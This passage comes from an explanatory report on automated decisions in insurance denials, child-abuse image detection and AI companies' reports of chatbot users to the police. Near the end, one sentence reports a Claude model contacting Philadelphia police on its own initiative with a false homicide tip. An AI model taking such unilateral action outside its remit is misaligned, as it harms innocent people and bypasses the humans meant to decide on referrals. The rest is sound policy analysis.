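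Firmer figures exist for *prior authorization*, in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve care before providing it. KFF, a health policy organization, analyzed insurers' reports to the government in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

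Successful appeals therefore amount to about 9% of all denials. The error rate could be as low as 9% if every unappealed denial was correct, and would be about 98% if they were all wrong. The appeal figures alone can't narrow this range, because people don't choose at random whether to appeal. The table shows two invented sets of 1,000 denials in which every appeal is decided correctly.

| | If 30% of denials are wrong | If 90% of denials are wrong |
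|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials, and how many patients appeal | 300, of which 90 | 900, of which 90 |
| Correct denials, and how many patients appeal | 700, of which 21 | 100, of which 21 |
| Total appeals | 111 | 111 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 81% | 81% |

Both are close to the real figures for 2024. In the 30% case, patients appeal mostly when they have a good reason. In the 90% case, most patients with a good reason never appeal, perhaps because they are too ill, don't know they can, or have no relative to do it for them. That is quite plausible for people in nursing facilities.

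A denial that was later reversed may also have been correct given the information the insurer had. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the necessary documents.

Reviewing a random sample of denials avoids the bias of looking only at those that were appealed. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reviewed a random sample from one week in June 2019 and reported in 2022 that 13% of the refused prior authorization requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is well below 80%, but it still means many patients, because insurers issue millions of denials a year. The sample covered all kinds of care and many insurers, so it doesn't give an error rate for nH Predict either.

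Denial rates also need careful interpretation. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of prior authorization requests in 2024, the highest share among the large insurers KFF compared, while Humana denied 5.8% and Elevance 4.2%. But UnitedHealth received the fewest requests per member of these three. Multiplying each company's denial rate by its requests per member gives about 13 denials per 100 members at all three. If an insurer stops requiring approval for routine care, its denial rate will rise even if it denies no more requests than before.

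### When a successful appeal comes too late

Post-acute care needs approval before or during treatment, so patients whose coverage stops must pay for it themselves or go without. Payment after a successful appeal comes too late for a patient who has already gone home and fallen. The complaint describes people who went without care and then got worse or died.

Medicare has a fast appeal for these cases, much quicker than anything Michigan or HMRC offered. The patient must get notice at least two days before coverage ends and has until noon on the day before it ends to ask an independent organization for a review. The organization usually decides within a day or so of receiving the records. But the patient has to act within those hours while recovering from a stroke or a fracture, and if she stays and loses, she owes the cost of every day after the cutoff, a risk many families can't take.

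The later levels of appeal are far slower. STAT reported that Frances Walter waited more than a year before a federal judge found that her insurer owed her for over three weeks of care. By then she had spent her savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public program for people with little money.

Tunheim contrasted the plaintiffs' situation with an earlier case in which his court had found no irreparable harm because the patient's benefits continued during the appeal. Insurers could remove much of the danger by continuing to pay until the first independent review is over. Suppose the review takes three days, a day in the facility costs $500, and sending a patient home too early does $10,000 of harm on average. Waiting then costs at most $1,500 if the patient is ready to leave. By the threshold in the opening section, the insurer should stop paying before the review ends only if it is more than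 87% sure she is ready. A forecast based on similar patients will rarely justify that much confidence about one person.

### Cigna's batches of denials

Cigna, another large insurer, used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which checked the procedure on a bill against the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. If there was no match, the system flagged the claim for denial, and a company doctor signed off on the denial.

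In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Together, the denials would have taken about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for one doctor. Potter writes that the complaint in a lawsuit against Cigna also describes doctors denying claims in batches at about one a second.

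A doctor cannot open a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, let alone review it. The average probably reflects a doctor approving a long list of flagged claims at once, which would not have changed the share of flags that were correct. But the doctor's signature made the denials look like medical decisions, which could discourage patients from questioning them.

Cigna has said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool for common, inexpensive tests, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. This makes it different from nH Predict, because a patient with an unexpected bill for a blood test has time to dispute it. An insurer can reasonably automate more when a mistake costs little and is easy to correct. Cigna could still have made disputes easy and told customers when a computer had rejected their claim.

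The Cigna case is also at the stage of deciding who can sue together. The *Minute Order* (2026) from the federal court in eastern California gave the plaintiffs until October 15, 2026 to file their request and Cigna until December 23 to oppose it.

### Rules on automated denials

Federal rules already require Medicare Advantage insurers to consider the individual patient's medical history, physician's recommendations and clinical notes when they decide whether care is medically necessary. A 2023 rule, which applies to coverage from 2024 onward, also bars them from using stricter criteria than traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself.

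In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, said that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict the length of a stay but may not end coverage because of the prediction alone. The insurer must first reassess the patient and find that she no longer needs that level of care. If UnitedHealth's description of its reviews is accurate, the company meets this requirement to verify before acting.

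Compliance is hard to verify from outside, because a denial letter does not show how long a physician spent on the case. The data that insurers have had to report also do not separate nursing care from other services. KFF writes that CMS is testing more detailed reporting in 2026 and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. Reports on how long reviewers spend on each case, and how often they depart from a tool's recommendation, would be better evidence of whether anyone is checking those recommendations.

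California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies similar principles to state-regulated health plans. A tool used to review care must use the patient's own history and circumstances, not solely data about a group. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary.

Other states have followed with different wording. Maryland's law is close to California's, and Nebraska bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgment, so a doctor signing off on claims in batches would plainly break the rule. Texas goes furthest by prohibiting automated systems from making such denials "wholly or partly". European data protection law treats the same problem as a question of when a score counts as the decision.

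An insurer could arguably comply with a ban on relying "solely" on software just by having a person sign the decision. Arizona's approach is better because it specifies what that person must do.

These state laws probably wouldn't have helped the *Lokken* plaintiffs. Tunheim dismissed their claims under California, Minnesota and Oregon statutes because the Medicare Act overrides them. State insurance rules also generally don't apply to the many large employers that pay for their workers' care directly.

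### The WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare has mostly paid for care without requiring approval first. On January 1, 2026, CMS began testing the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. In this model, technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests for a short list of services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds, nerve stimulator implants and some orthopedic treatments for pain.

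The design accounts for some of the problems above. CMS left out emergency care and services where a significant delay would put patients at substantial risk, so most patients should be able to wait while someone checks the request. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment, and doctors can resubmit a refused request with more evidence.

The payment terms are more worrying because CMS pays the companies a share of the spending that their reviews prevent. CMS adjusts the payments for quality, but a company still earns more when it refuses more care, and the patient bears most of the harm when a refusal is wrong. This incentive makes the clinicians' independence very important.

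Earlier programs give some idea of what to expect. CMS found that requiring approval for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips saved about $650 million over four years. KFF reports that reviewers refused 22.9% of requests in 2024 for the services that already needed approval in traditional Medicare, about three times the rate in Medicare Advantage. Only 28.7% of first-level appeals succeeded in 2022, the latest year with comparable figures.

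Those refusals may have been sounder than the ones in Medicare Advantage, or appeals may have been harder to win. The services and the people who appeal also differ. For WISeR, CMS could avoid this uncertainty by having independent physicians recheck a random sample of refusals from the start, including those that nobody appeals.

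## Automated reports of child abuse images

When an online platform's software detects what looks like a sexual image of a child, the first person to see the image may be a police detective. In October 2020, Google's software flagged about 220 files in Stephen Johnson's account and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for such reports. According to the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026), NCMEC's computers ran an automated inquiry and forwarded the results and the files to the police. Nobody at Google or NCMEC had opened any of the files. Detective Thomas Sullivan opened three or four in December and found that the software had flagged them correctly. A jury later convicted Johnson.

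NCMEC's CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, over 99% of them from companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The trust each report deserves depends partly on the kind of detector that flagged the material.

### Matching known images and judging new ones

One kind of detector looks for copies of images that a human reviewer has already judged to show abuse. A program converts each of these files into a *hash*, a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. The platform then computes the hash of each new upload and compares it with the stored hashes.

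Changing even one pixel of an image changes its exact hash, so a match practically proves that two files are identical. The Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Brillhart* (2026) collects estimates of the chance that two different files share a hash, ranging from less than one in a billion to about one in nine quintillion.

An exact hash is also easy to evade, because cropping an image changes it. Companies therefore also use looser fingerprints, which, as the privacy group EPIC points out, are designed to match files that have been slightly altered and are no longer identical. Google's video tool, for example, flags slightly modified copies and videos that contain only part of a known one. The one-in-a-billion estimates apply less as the matching gets looser.

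A match can also repeat a person's mistake. If the first reviewer misjudged an innocent picture, the software will flag everyone who has a copy. NCMEC's analysts look at an image at least three times before adding it to the list of 12.1 million hashes that NCMEC shares with 78 companies. Google also has its own list, based on its reviewers' judgments. It apparently keeps only the hashes, so nobody can check the decision against the original image.

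The other kind of detector is a *classifier*, a model trained on labelled examples to estimate whether a new image shows abuse. Unlike a hash list, it can find images that nobody has reported before, including images of a child who is still being abused. But its task is much harder, because a photograph of a naked child may be evidence of a crime or may have been taken at a doctor's request, and the picture alone may not show which.

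If a platform scans a billion innocent images a day with a matching tool that errs once in 50 billion comparisons, a rate that one federal appeals court accepted, it will get one false match about every 50 days. A classifier that wrongly flags one in 100,000 of those images will produce 10,000 false flags a day. The classifier's rate is hypothetical, but it would be impressive. Its mistakes would mostly affect people, such as parents, whose innocent pictures resemble abuse.

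### What platforms must report

The federal reporting law, 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, requires online providers to report to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible after they obtain "actual knowledge" of an apparent child abuse image offense. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to the enticement and sex trafficking of children. The U.S. Code's *18 U.S.C. § 2258A Reporting Requirements of Providers* (2023) uses "may" rather than "shall" for offenses that someone may be planning, so reporting those is optional. The law doesn't require companies to report every danger they notice, and AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to report chatbot users who seem likely to hurt someone.

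The law expressly does not require providers to monitor users or "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for this material. Google and many others scan voluntarily. This helps prosecutors, because the Constitution's limits on searches bind the government and not private companies. If the law forced Google to search, defendants could argue that Google was acting as a government agent and needed a warrant.

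Under the current U.S. Code, a large provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that. The maximum for a first failure was $150,000 in the U.S. Code (2022). A mistaken report carries no comparable fine, although a provider can be liable for intentional or reckless misconduct.

A company that finds suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) therefore has good reason to report it even when the evidence is weak. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* describes this tendency to over-report and attributes it to the criminal penalties and reputational damage a company risks if it misses anything. The bank in the opening section had a similar incentive to freeze accounts. A platform can avoid the duty to report by not scanning at all, because then it won't know what its users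 store.

### The father who photographed his son for a doctor

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and painful. Kashmir Hill of the New York Times told his story in *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), identifying him only as Mark. It was a Friday night during the pandemic, and the family booked a video consultation for the next morning. A nurse asked them to send photographs for the doctor to look at beforehand.

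Mark's phone automatically copied the pictures to his Google account. Google's software flagged them, a human reviewer agreed, and the company reported him. Two days after he took the photographs, Google disabled his account for "harmful content". The Daily Beast's *Google Brought Cops Down on Dad Who Took Medical Pics* lists what he lost, including his contacts, emails, years of photographs and phone plan.

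That December he received a letter from the San Francisco police saying that they had investigated him. An investigator had demanded everything in his account, from his location history to his messages, according to Hill's story as quoted by the blog Max Frequency (2022). The police concluded that there had been "no crime committed". Mark sent Google the document that said so, but Google refused to restore his account. It did not reverse its decision after the New York Times asked about the case, according to the digital rights group EFF.

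A human had reviewed the flag, but the reviewer judged the same picture as the software and also didn't know about the nurse's request or the appointment with the doctor. Mark's innocence depended on these facts, which the photograph didn't show. EFF writes that Google employees also went through his whole collection of family photographs, but more pictures wouldn't have explained why he took these ones.

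Ordinary quality checks could easily miss this kind of failure. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 images, of which 900 show abuse, 80 are harmless in a way a person can easily see, and 20 are medical photographs. A reviewer confirms all 900, clears 78 of the 80, and wrongly confirms 18 of the 20 medical photographs. She is right in 98% of cases, and 98% of the images she confirms show abuse, but she has reported nine out of ten of the parents who were only trying to get medical help.

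Google could not safely have asked Mark for an explanation first, because a warning would give a real abuser time to destroy evidence or threaten the child. But the law only required Google to report what it believed was an apparent offense, not to close the account. Google could have blocked the flagged photographs and left Mark's email and phone working while the police investigated. After the police cleared him, Google no longer had an investigation to protect, and it had better evidence than its software or reviewer had used.

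Gizmodo describes a case like Mark's, in which a father in Houston photographed his son at a pediatrician's request and lost his email account while he was buying a house. The police cleared him too. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and many parents would not want to talk about it publicly. Google filed more than 600,000 reports in 2021 and disabled more than 270,000 accounts, according to IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022), but those totals do not show how many users were innocent.

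### Whether the police may open the file

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires the police to get a warrant before they search someone's private property. Under the *private search doctrine*, they may repeat a search that a private party has already made, but may not go further without a warrant. In the leading Supreme Court case, FedEx employees opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder and called federal agents. The agents could look at the bags without a warrant because the employees had already seen them.

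Courts disagree about what this means when only a computer has examined a file. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four of Luke Wilson's email attachments to known images. Google sent them to NCMEC with a standard label that gave only the child's general age group and the type of content. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened them. An agent in San Diego opened them without a warrant and used what he saw to get warrants for Wilson's email account and home.

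The court held that the agent had gone further than Google because he learned exactly what the images showed, which he couldn't have known from the label, and looked at private files that no other person had viewed. The government also hadn't proved that the images were exact duplicates of ones that a Google employee had seen. The court vacated Wilson's conviction. A year earlier, a California appeals court had found the search of the same four images lawful.

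In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit agreed that the police need a warrant in these circumstances. It reasoned that Ryan Maher kept his privacy in his own file even though a Google employee had looked at another person's. But the court let his conviction stand because the police had believed in good faith that they could open the file without a warrant. It also said the match might well have been enough for a judge to issue one.

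The Fourth Circuit reached a similar result in 2026. The Eleventh Circuit reached the opposite result in July of that year, joining the Fifth and Sixth. It described a hash as a transformation of the image data itself, not a label attached to it, and considered a computer less likely than a person to mismatch two pictures. Three weeks later, the D.C. Circuit declined to take a side in Johnson's case. It noted that the earlier cases had involved exact matches, while Google's video tool also matches partial and altered copies.

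These rulings make it legally useful for someone at the company to look at a file before reporting it. If a Google employee had opened Wilson's four attachments, the police could have looked at them without a warrant. According to the Eleventh Circuit, Yahoo's policy was to have a person check every file in the reports it sent about Richard Brillhart. The police can also get a warrant before they open anything, as the San Diego task force now does whenever the company has not viewed the images.

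Under the private search doctrine, it matters whether a person looked at the image, regardless of whether she knew enough to judge it. When a file exactly matches an image that analysts have already checked three times, a human look adds little certainty, and somebody has to see the abuse again. NCMEC uses automated matching partly to spare its staff from viewing duplicates. When a classifier flags an image, a reviewer can catch obvious mistakes, but Mark's reviewer evidently needed information from outside the picture. A review policy designed only to keep evidence admissible could satisfy a court and still lead to innocent parents being reported to the police.

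### How many reports lead nowhere

NCMEC calls a report a *referral* if it contains enough information for the police to act on, and *informational* if it doesn't or if the image has already circulated widely. For 2025 it counts over 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. Together these exceed the 21.3 million reports it received, so they can't be read as shares of that total. An informational report may concern a real abuse image that thousands of people have forwarded, so it isn't necessarily a false alarm.

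More than 10% of companies' reports lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offense happened. This figure does not measure how often reports were wrong about the image.

German police figures come closer to measuring whether a reported crime is real. NCMEC sends the police reports about users in Germany, and a graphic from the federal police, the BKA, shows that the number rose from 55,635 in 2020 to 205,728 in 2024. According to BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), 106,353 of the 2024 reports were criminally relevant under German law and 99,375, or 48%, were not. Some of the latter may have been software errors, and others may have concerned material that is illegal in the United States but legal in Germany.

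The BKA's president said that the 2024 reports led the agency to forward cases to state authorities about 16,000 times, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. One case can combine many reports (Google sent 19 about Johnson alone), so the remaining reports were not necessarily worthless.

According to *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026), the BKA itself also accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography because of two legal YouTube videos. The police had apparently not looked at the videos, and they admitted the mistake only after a journalist asked.

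The largest recent group of unusable reports came from Amazon, which scans the data it collects for training AI models. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) attributes 1.1 million of 2025's 1.5 million AI-related reports to Amazon's AI services and says they contained no actionable information. Amazon had found the images in data from outside sources such as the public web. It had no user to name, and it told NCMEC little or nothing about where the images came from.

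Amazon's scan compared the data with known abuse images, using what a spokesperson called "an over-inclusive threshold" that produced "a high percentage of false positives". The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) includes this explanation and NCMEC's complaint that the reports were unusable. The threshold makes sense for cleaning training data, because throwing out an innocent picture does almost no harm. But Amazon also used the scan's results for reporting, where each false match can take up somebody's time.

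None of Amazon's reports involved AI-generated images, but the total misled many people into thinking that such images had increased sharply. NCMEC's form had a single checkbox for "Generative AI", which could mean that a user had made an abuse image with AI or that a company had found an old photograph in its training data. An AI agent that received only the checked box couldn't tell which had happened. A letter published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society blamed the form's design as well as Amazon. NCMEC says that Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

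| Figure | What it counts | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 million informational reports, 2025 (NCMEC) | Reports with too little information, or widely shared images | How many images showed no abuse |
| Over 10% of company reports, 2025 (NCMEC) | Reports with no usable location | Whether the content was illegal |
| 1.1 million Amazon reports, 2025 (NCMEC) | Possible matches in AI training data, with no actionable information | How many matches were false |
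| 99,375 reports to Germany, 2024 (BMI, BKA and UBSKM) | Reports that were not criminally relevant in Germany | Whether software made a mistake |
| About 16,000 cases, 2024 (heise online) | Times the BKA forwarded a case to state authorities | How many reports each case combined |

None of these figures measures the detectors' precision. To measure it, someone would have to check a random sample of each company's reports, including what the police learned later, and count exact matches, looser matches and classifiers' flags separately.

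### When weak evidence is enough

The best argument for reporting on weak evidence is that a missed report can leave a child with an abuser. In 2025 NCMEC marked over 53,000 reports as urgent for the police, including those in which a child seemed to be in immediate danger. German police also depend on these reports for much of their work, according to the members of parliament whose questions appear in Bundestag (2025).

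A very large *L*, the loss from failing to act on a correct flag, pushes the opening section's threshold for acting, *H* / (*H* + *L*), close to zero. But *H* and *L* depend on the action, so one threshold can't serve for reporting someone, searching his home and closing his account. The units of harm in this example are invented:

| Action | *H*, harm if the flag is wrong | *L*, loss from not acting if it is right | Threshold |
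|---|---|---|---|
| Report that a trained person reads and can discard | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Search of a home | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Closing the whole account now instead of after the inquiry | 500 | 100 | 83% |

The low threshold for a report depends on somebody reading the report critically before anything worse happens. If the police search a home based on the report alone, the report has the same *H* as a search. Closing the account has a much higher threshold because it does little to protect a child once the company has blocked the images and told the police. On these numbers, a company with a flag that is 5% likely to be right should report the user but keep the account open, and the police should look for more evidence before searching the user's home.

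Speed is a weaker argument for skipping human review, at least in routine cases. NCMEC received Google's report about Maher on January 28, 2020 and forwarded it to the New York State Police seven weeks later, on March 16, so a few minutes of review at Google would hardly have mattered. In an emergency, a company can report immediately and have someone review the file while the report is on its way.

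Weak reports can also delay help for other children. In 2025, NCMEC identified only about one report in 400 as urgent. Spending one minute on each of Amazon's 1.1 million reports would take one person about nine years of full-time work. Automated sorting can reduce that burden if the reports contain the right details. Google already tells NCMEC whether a person viewed the file. It could also state whether the match was exact. The D.C. Circuit could not determine this for Johnson's files almost six years after Google had reported them.

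## AI companies' reports of chatbot users to the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of someone who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, eight months later. Staff reviewed the account and banned it but did not tell the police. The US law that requires platforms to report child abuse images doesn't cover threats of violence, so OpenAI applied its own rules in deciding whether to report the account.

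### Why OpenAI did not call the police

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister about two weeks after the shooting. The reviewers banned the account for breaking OpenAI's rules but did not refer the case to the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had used similar wording publicly in 2025, when it said it might contact the police about "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" (quoted by Al-Sibai in Futurism).

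Requiring a threat to be imminent makes sense for an emergency call, but it also rules out reporting the cases that the police have the most time to check. In June 2025, the police could have spent weeks talking to the person's family, looking into access to weapons or involving a doctor, without sending armed officers to anyone's home.

The ban did little to protect anyone outside OpenAI. The shooter had used a second account, which OpenAI found only after the shooter's name became public. The company has a system for catching banned users who come back, but it did not catch the shooter.

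By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. A user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before staff could treat the risk as imminent. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

OpenAI says it would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account to the police, reversing its original decision, but it now knows that the account's owner went on to kill people. A better test would be to apply the new criteria to all the accounts OpenAI banned for violence in 2025 and count how many it would now refer. The public wording doesn't help much, because OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still requires "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", which is almost the same wording as before.

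TechCrunch reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized to the community in April 2026. According to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits around the start of September, and the province's premier blamed OpenAI for leaving mediation.

British Columbia filed its own lawsuit in California on September 21. The province claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). No court has tested this claim. For it to be true, the police would have had to act on the call in June, and their action would have had to make a difference the following February.

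The province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share the shooter's chat history with her government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without the chat history, the public can't check the province's claim or OpenAI's judgment that the messages showed no imminent plan.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a similar complaint by a stalking victim in another California lawsuit. She says OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human team reviewed it the next day. The chats named people he was targeting, and one was titled "Violence list expansion". She alleges that OpenAI failed to warn anyone named in them or suspend his access. If she is right, a better detector wouldn't have helped in either case, because the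 failures came after the software had flagged the accounts.

### Anthropic's referrals in San Francisco and Florida

Two referrals by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, became public in September 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, compiles a timeline from the local news site the San Francisco Standard and other reports.

On a Friday afternoon in August, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic called the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told the Standard he had been joking. By September 4 the police had not arrested or charged him.

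The Florida case moved faster. At 5:10 a.m. on Saturday, September 26, a 30-year-old woman told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. Shortly after 1 a.m. on Sunday, she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a review team read them, and the company told the police.

Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and court records list a felony charge filed on September 30 (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*). According to the sheriff, she told investigators she used AI like a "diary". The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing where a defendant answers the charge, for November 2.

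| Case | Alarming message | Human review | Report to the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge (OpenAI) | Flagged in June 2025 | Before the ban that month | None before the shooting in February 2026 |
| San Francisco (Anthropic) | Friday afternoon, August 2026 | Time not public | Tuesday, 9 a.m. |
| Florida (Anthropic) | September 26 and 27, 2026 | Time not public | Time not public, but charge filed on September 30 |

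More than three and a half days passed between the San Francisco message and the call. The delay may have been reasonable if staff spent that time checking whether the man was dangerous. But if the message sat unread over the weekend, the delay was useless and could have been fatal had he been a real attacker. An Anthropic spokesperson said the process had worked as intended, but we can't tell from that which of the two happened.

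The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) summarizes police records that the Standard later obtained. Anthropic reported threats against its staff or offices to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026, and five of the threats came from conversations with Claude or with customer support. The company gave the police identifying details in all five cases, even when its security staff doubted the threat. In the August case, the employee who spoke to the police said he wasn't worried for his own safety but the company wanted a record.

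On July 29, a user threatened to bring 20 pounds of explosives to Anthropic's headquarters that afternoon. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. Anthropic filed its report the next day, which documented the threat but would have been too late to stop an attack. The analyst who spoke to the police did not find the threat credible, since no attack had happened.

Checking a threat can turn up evidence that the message itself doesn't contain. In June, a man in Oklahoma who couldn't get a refund or reach a human wrote in a support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. An Anthropic security employee ran a background check and found a criminal history involving violence. The employee considered the threat credible, though he told police that Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man later told the Standard that the company "did what it was supposed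 to do".

All five of these threats were against Anthropic itself, so the company was judging threats to its own safety. It had good reason to take them seriously. According to Brinsa, within days of the AR-15 messages a man came into the company's lobby and threatened that one of its executives would die, and guards had to stop him. But a company that would be harmed by a missed threat will report on weaker evidence than one that would lose nothing. OpenAI's reviewers were judging a danger to strangers in another country. The San Francisco records can't show whether Anthropic is as quick to report threats against other people, although the Florida case shows that it sometimes does.

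### From the flag to the police

A referral usually involves five steps. Software flags a conversation, a person reads it, someone decides whether it meets the threshold for referral, the company contacts the police, and the police decide what to do. OpenAI has described its part of this process in some detail.

| Step | What OpenAI has published | What Anthropic's policies leave open |
|---|---|---|
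| Detection | Classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists | How the monitoring works |
| Review | Trained staff read the flagged activity in context, including patterns over time | Who reviews, and how quickly |
| Threshold | An "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", assessed with structured criteria that OpenAI has not set out | What level of risk leads to a report |
| Referral | Staff investigate serious cases further before notifying the police | What happens to conversations that it doesn't report |

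The Anthropic column follows Brinsa, who points out that the company's policies describe what it *may* do. Its privacy policy, in force since September 10, 2026, allows it to share personal data when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property. Users can't tell from this which messages Anthropic will actually report. The Florida arrest report is the source for the description of Anthropic's software as looking for key phrases and threatening content.

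Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal that it follows worrying behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process", according to The American Prospect. This could improve its judgments, because repeated threats are stronger evidence than one angry message. It also means that the company monitors people who have no way of knowing about it or correcting a mistake.

Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno studied the published rules of Anthropic, Baidu and Meta, but not OpenAI, in a paper that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, released on November 23, 2026. According to Brinsa, they worked from what the companies say on their websites. Such a study can show which rules a company has announced, but not how its reviewers apply them to a particular message.

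OpenAI lets users appeal a ban but describes no way to appeal a referral to the police. Such an appeal would be hard to offer before the police act, because it would warn a real attacker.

By their own accounts, neither company lets software decide to call the police. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an AI-generated summary, credits OpenAI's automated system with detecting and reporting a threat, but OpenAI's policy puts human reviewers between those steps. A model that contacts the police on its own initiative is a different problem, as when a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip (Viviani, 2026, *Anthropic Claude AI model sends fake homicide tip to Philadelphia police*).

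### What the police receive

The police can find out things that a reviewer can't, such as whether the user owns a gun or has threatened someone in person. This is the best reason to refer a case that the messages alone can't settle. But the police need to see the messages too, and companies have sometimes withheld some or all of them.

In the August case, Anthropic told officers that the man was going to kill everyone at the company but did not give them the transcripts, according to Common Dreams. The American Prospect reports that the company cited an internal policy. Withholding a conversation usually protects a user's privacy, but the company had already given the police his name and accused him of planning a massacre, so withholding this one mainly prevented officers from judging whether he was joking.

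OpenAI has handed over users' messages without ChatGPT's replies. In a Florida case that The Daily Wire describes, a deputy read two months of a man's messages about attacking his former girlfriend and concluded that they showed rehearsal and planning. The man was also harassing her in real life, so there was evidence outside the chat. In a Brazilian case, the accused man's lawyer objected that investigators had received only the man's messages. The objection is reasonable because the replies can show that a user was writing a story with the chatbot or merely accepted an idea it suggested.

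Identifying details can also be wrong or incomplete. For the July bomb threat, the only address Anthropic could give was a P.O. box. An account's billing address may be out of date, and the person who pays for an account may not be the one who typed the message. Officers expecting a gunman could then arrive at the home of someone who has never seen the conversation.

The consequences also depend on which police force receives the report. In San Francisco, the man with the alleged AR-15 wasn't arrested in the weeks after the call. In Lee County, the woman faced a felony charge within four days of her first message. Her charge falls under a Florida law against written threats sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". McArthur (2022), in *Felony or free speech*, found that the authorities had used the same law to arrest at least two dozen children in that county since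 the start of 2020. A court may have to decide whether someone who thinks she is writing a diary has sent a threat, even though Anthropic's staff read what she wrote.

Police can respond to a company's report with an unexpected visit, which is unpleasant but does far less harm than an arrest. A South Korean man threatened Anthropic's headquarters in a conversation with Claude, and Anthropic passed his messages and details to the FBI. According to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026), police in South Korea visited him and found no dangerous materials.

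### What OpenAI's figure of 200 referrals leaves out

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. O'Leary's letter says that hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products, so that is at most about one user in a million. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't report everyone who writes something violent, but it doesn't show whether 200 referrals were too many or too few.

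Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no breakdown by country or outcome and no figure for an earlier quarter. The company also does not say how many conversations its software flagged or how many its staff reviewed. Reviewing 400 flagged accounts and referring half of them would be a very different process from reviewing 100,000 and referring one in 500, but both would produce 200 referrals.

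The number of mistaken referrals matters even more, but it is hard to define what counts as one. If the police visit a man who then never attacks anyone, the visit may have stopped him, or he may never have intended an attack. OpenAI could at least report how often the police found evidence outside the chat, such as a weapon or an earlier threat to the same victim, and how often they closed the case without action. To estimate missed threats, it would also have to look at people reviewers decided not to refer, starting with any who later committed violence.

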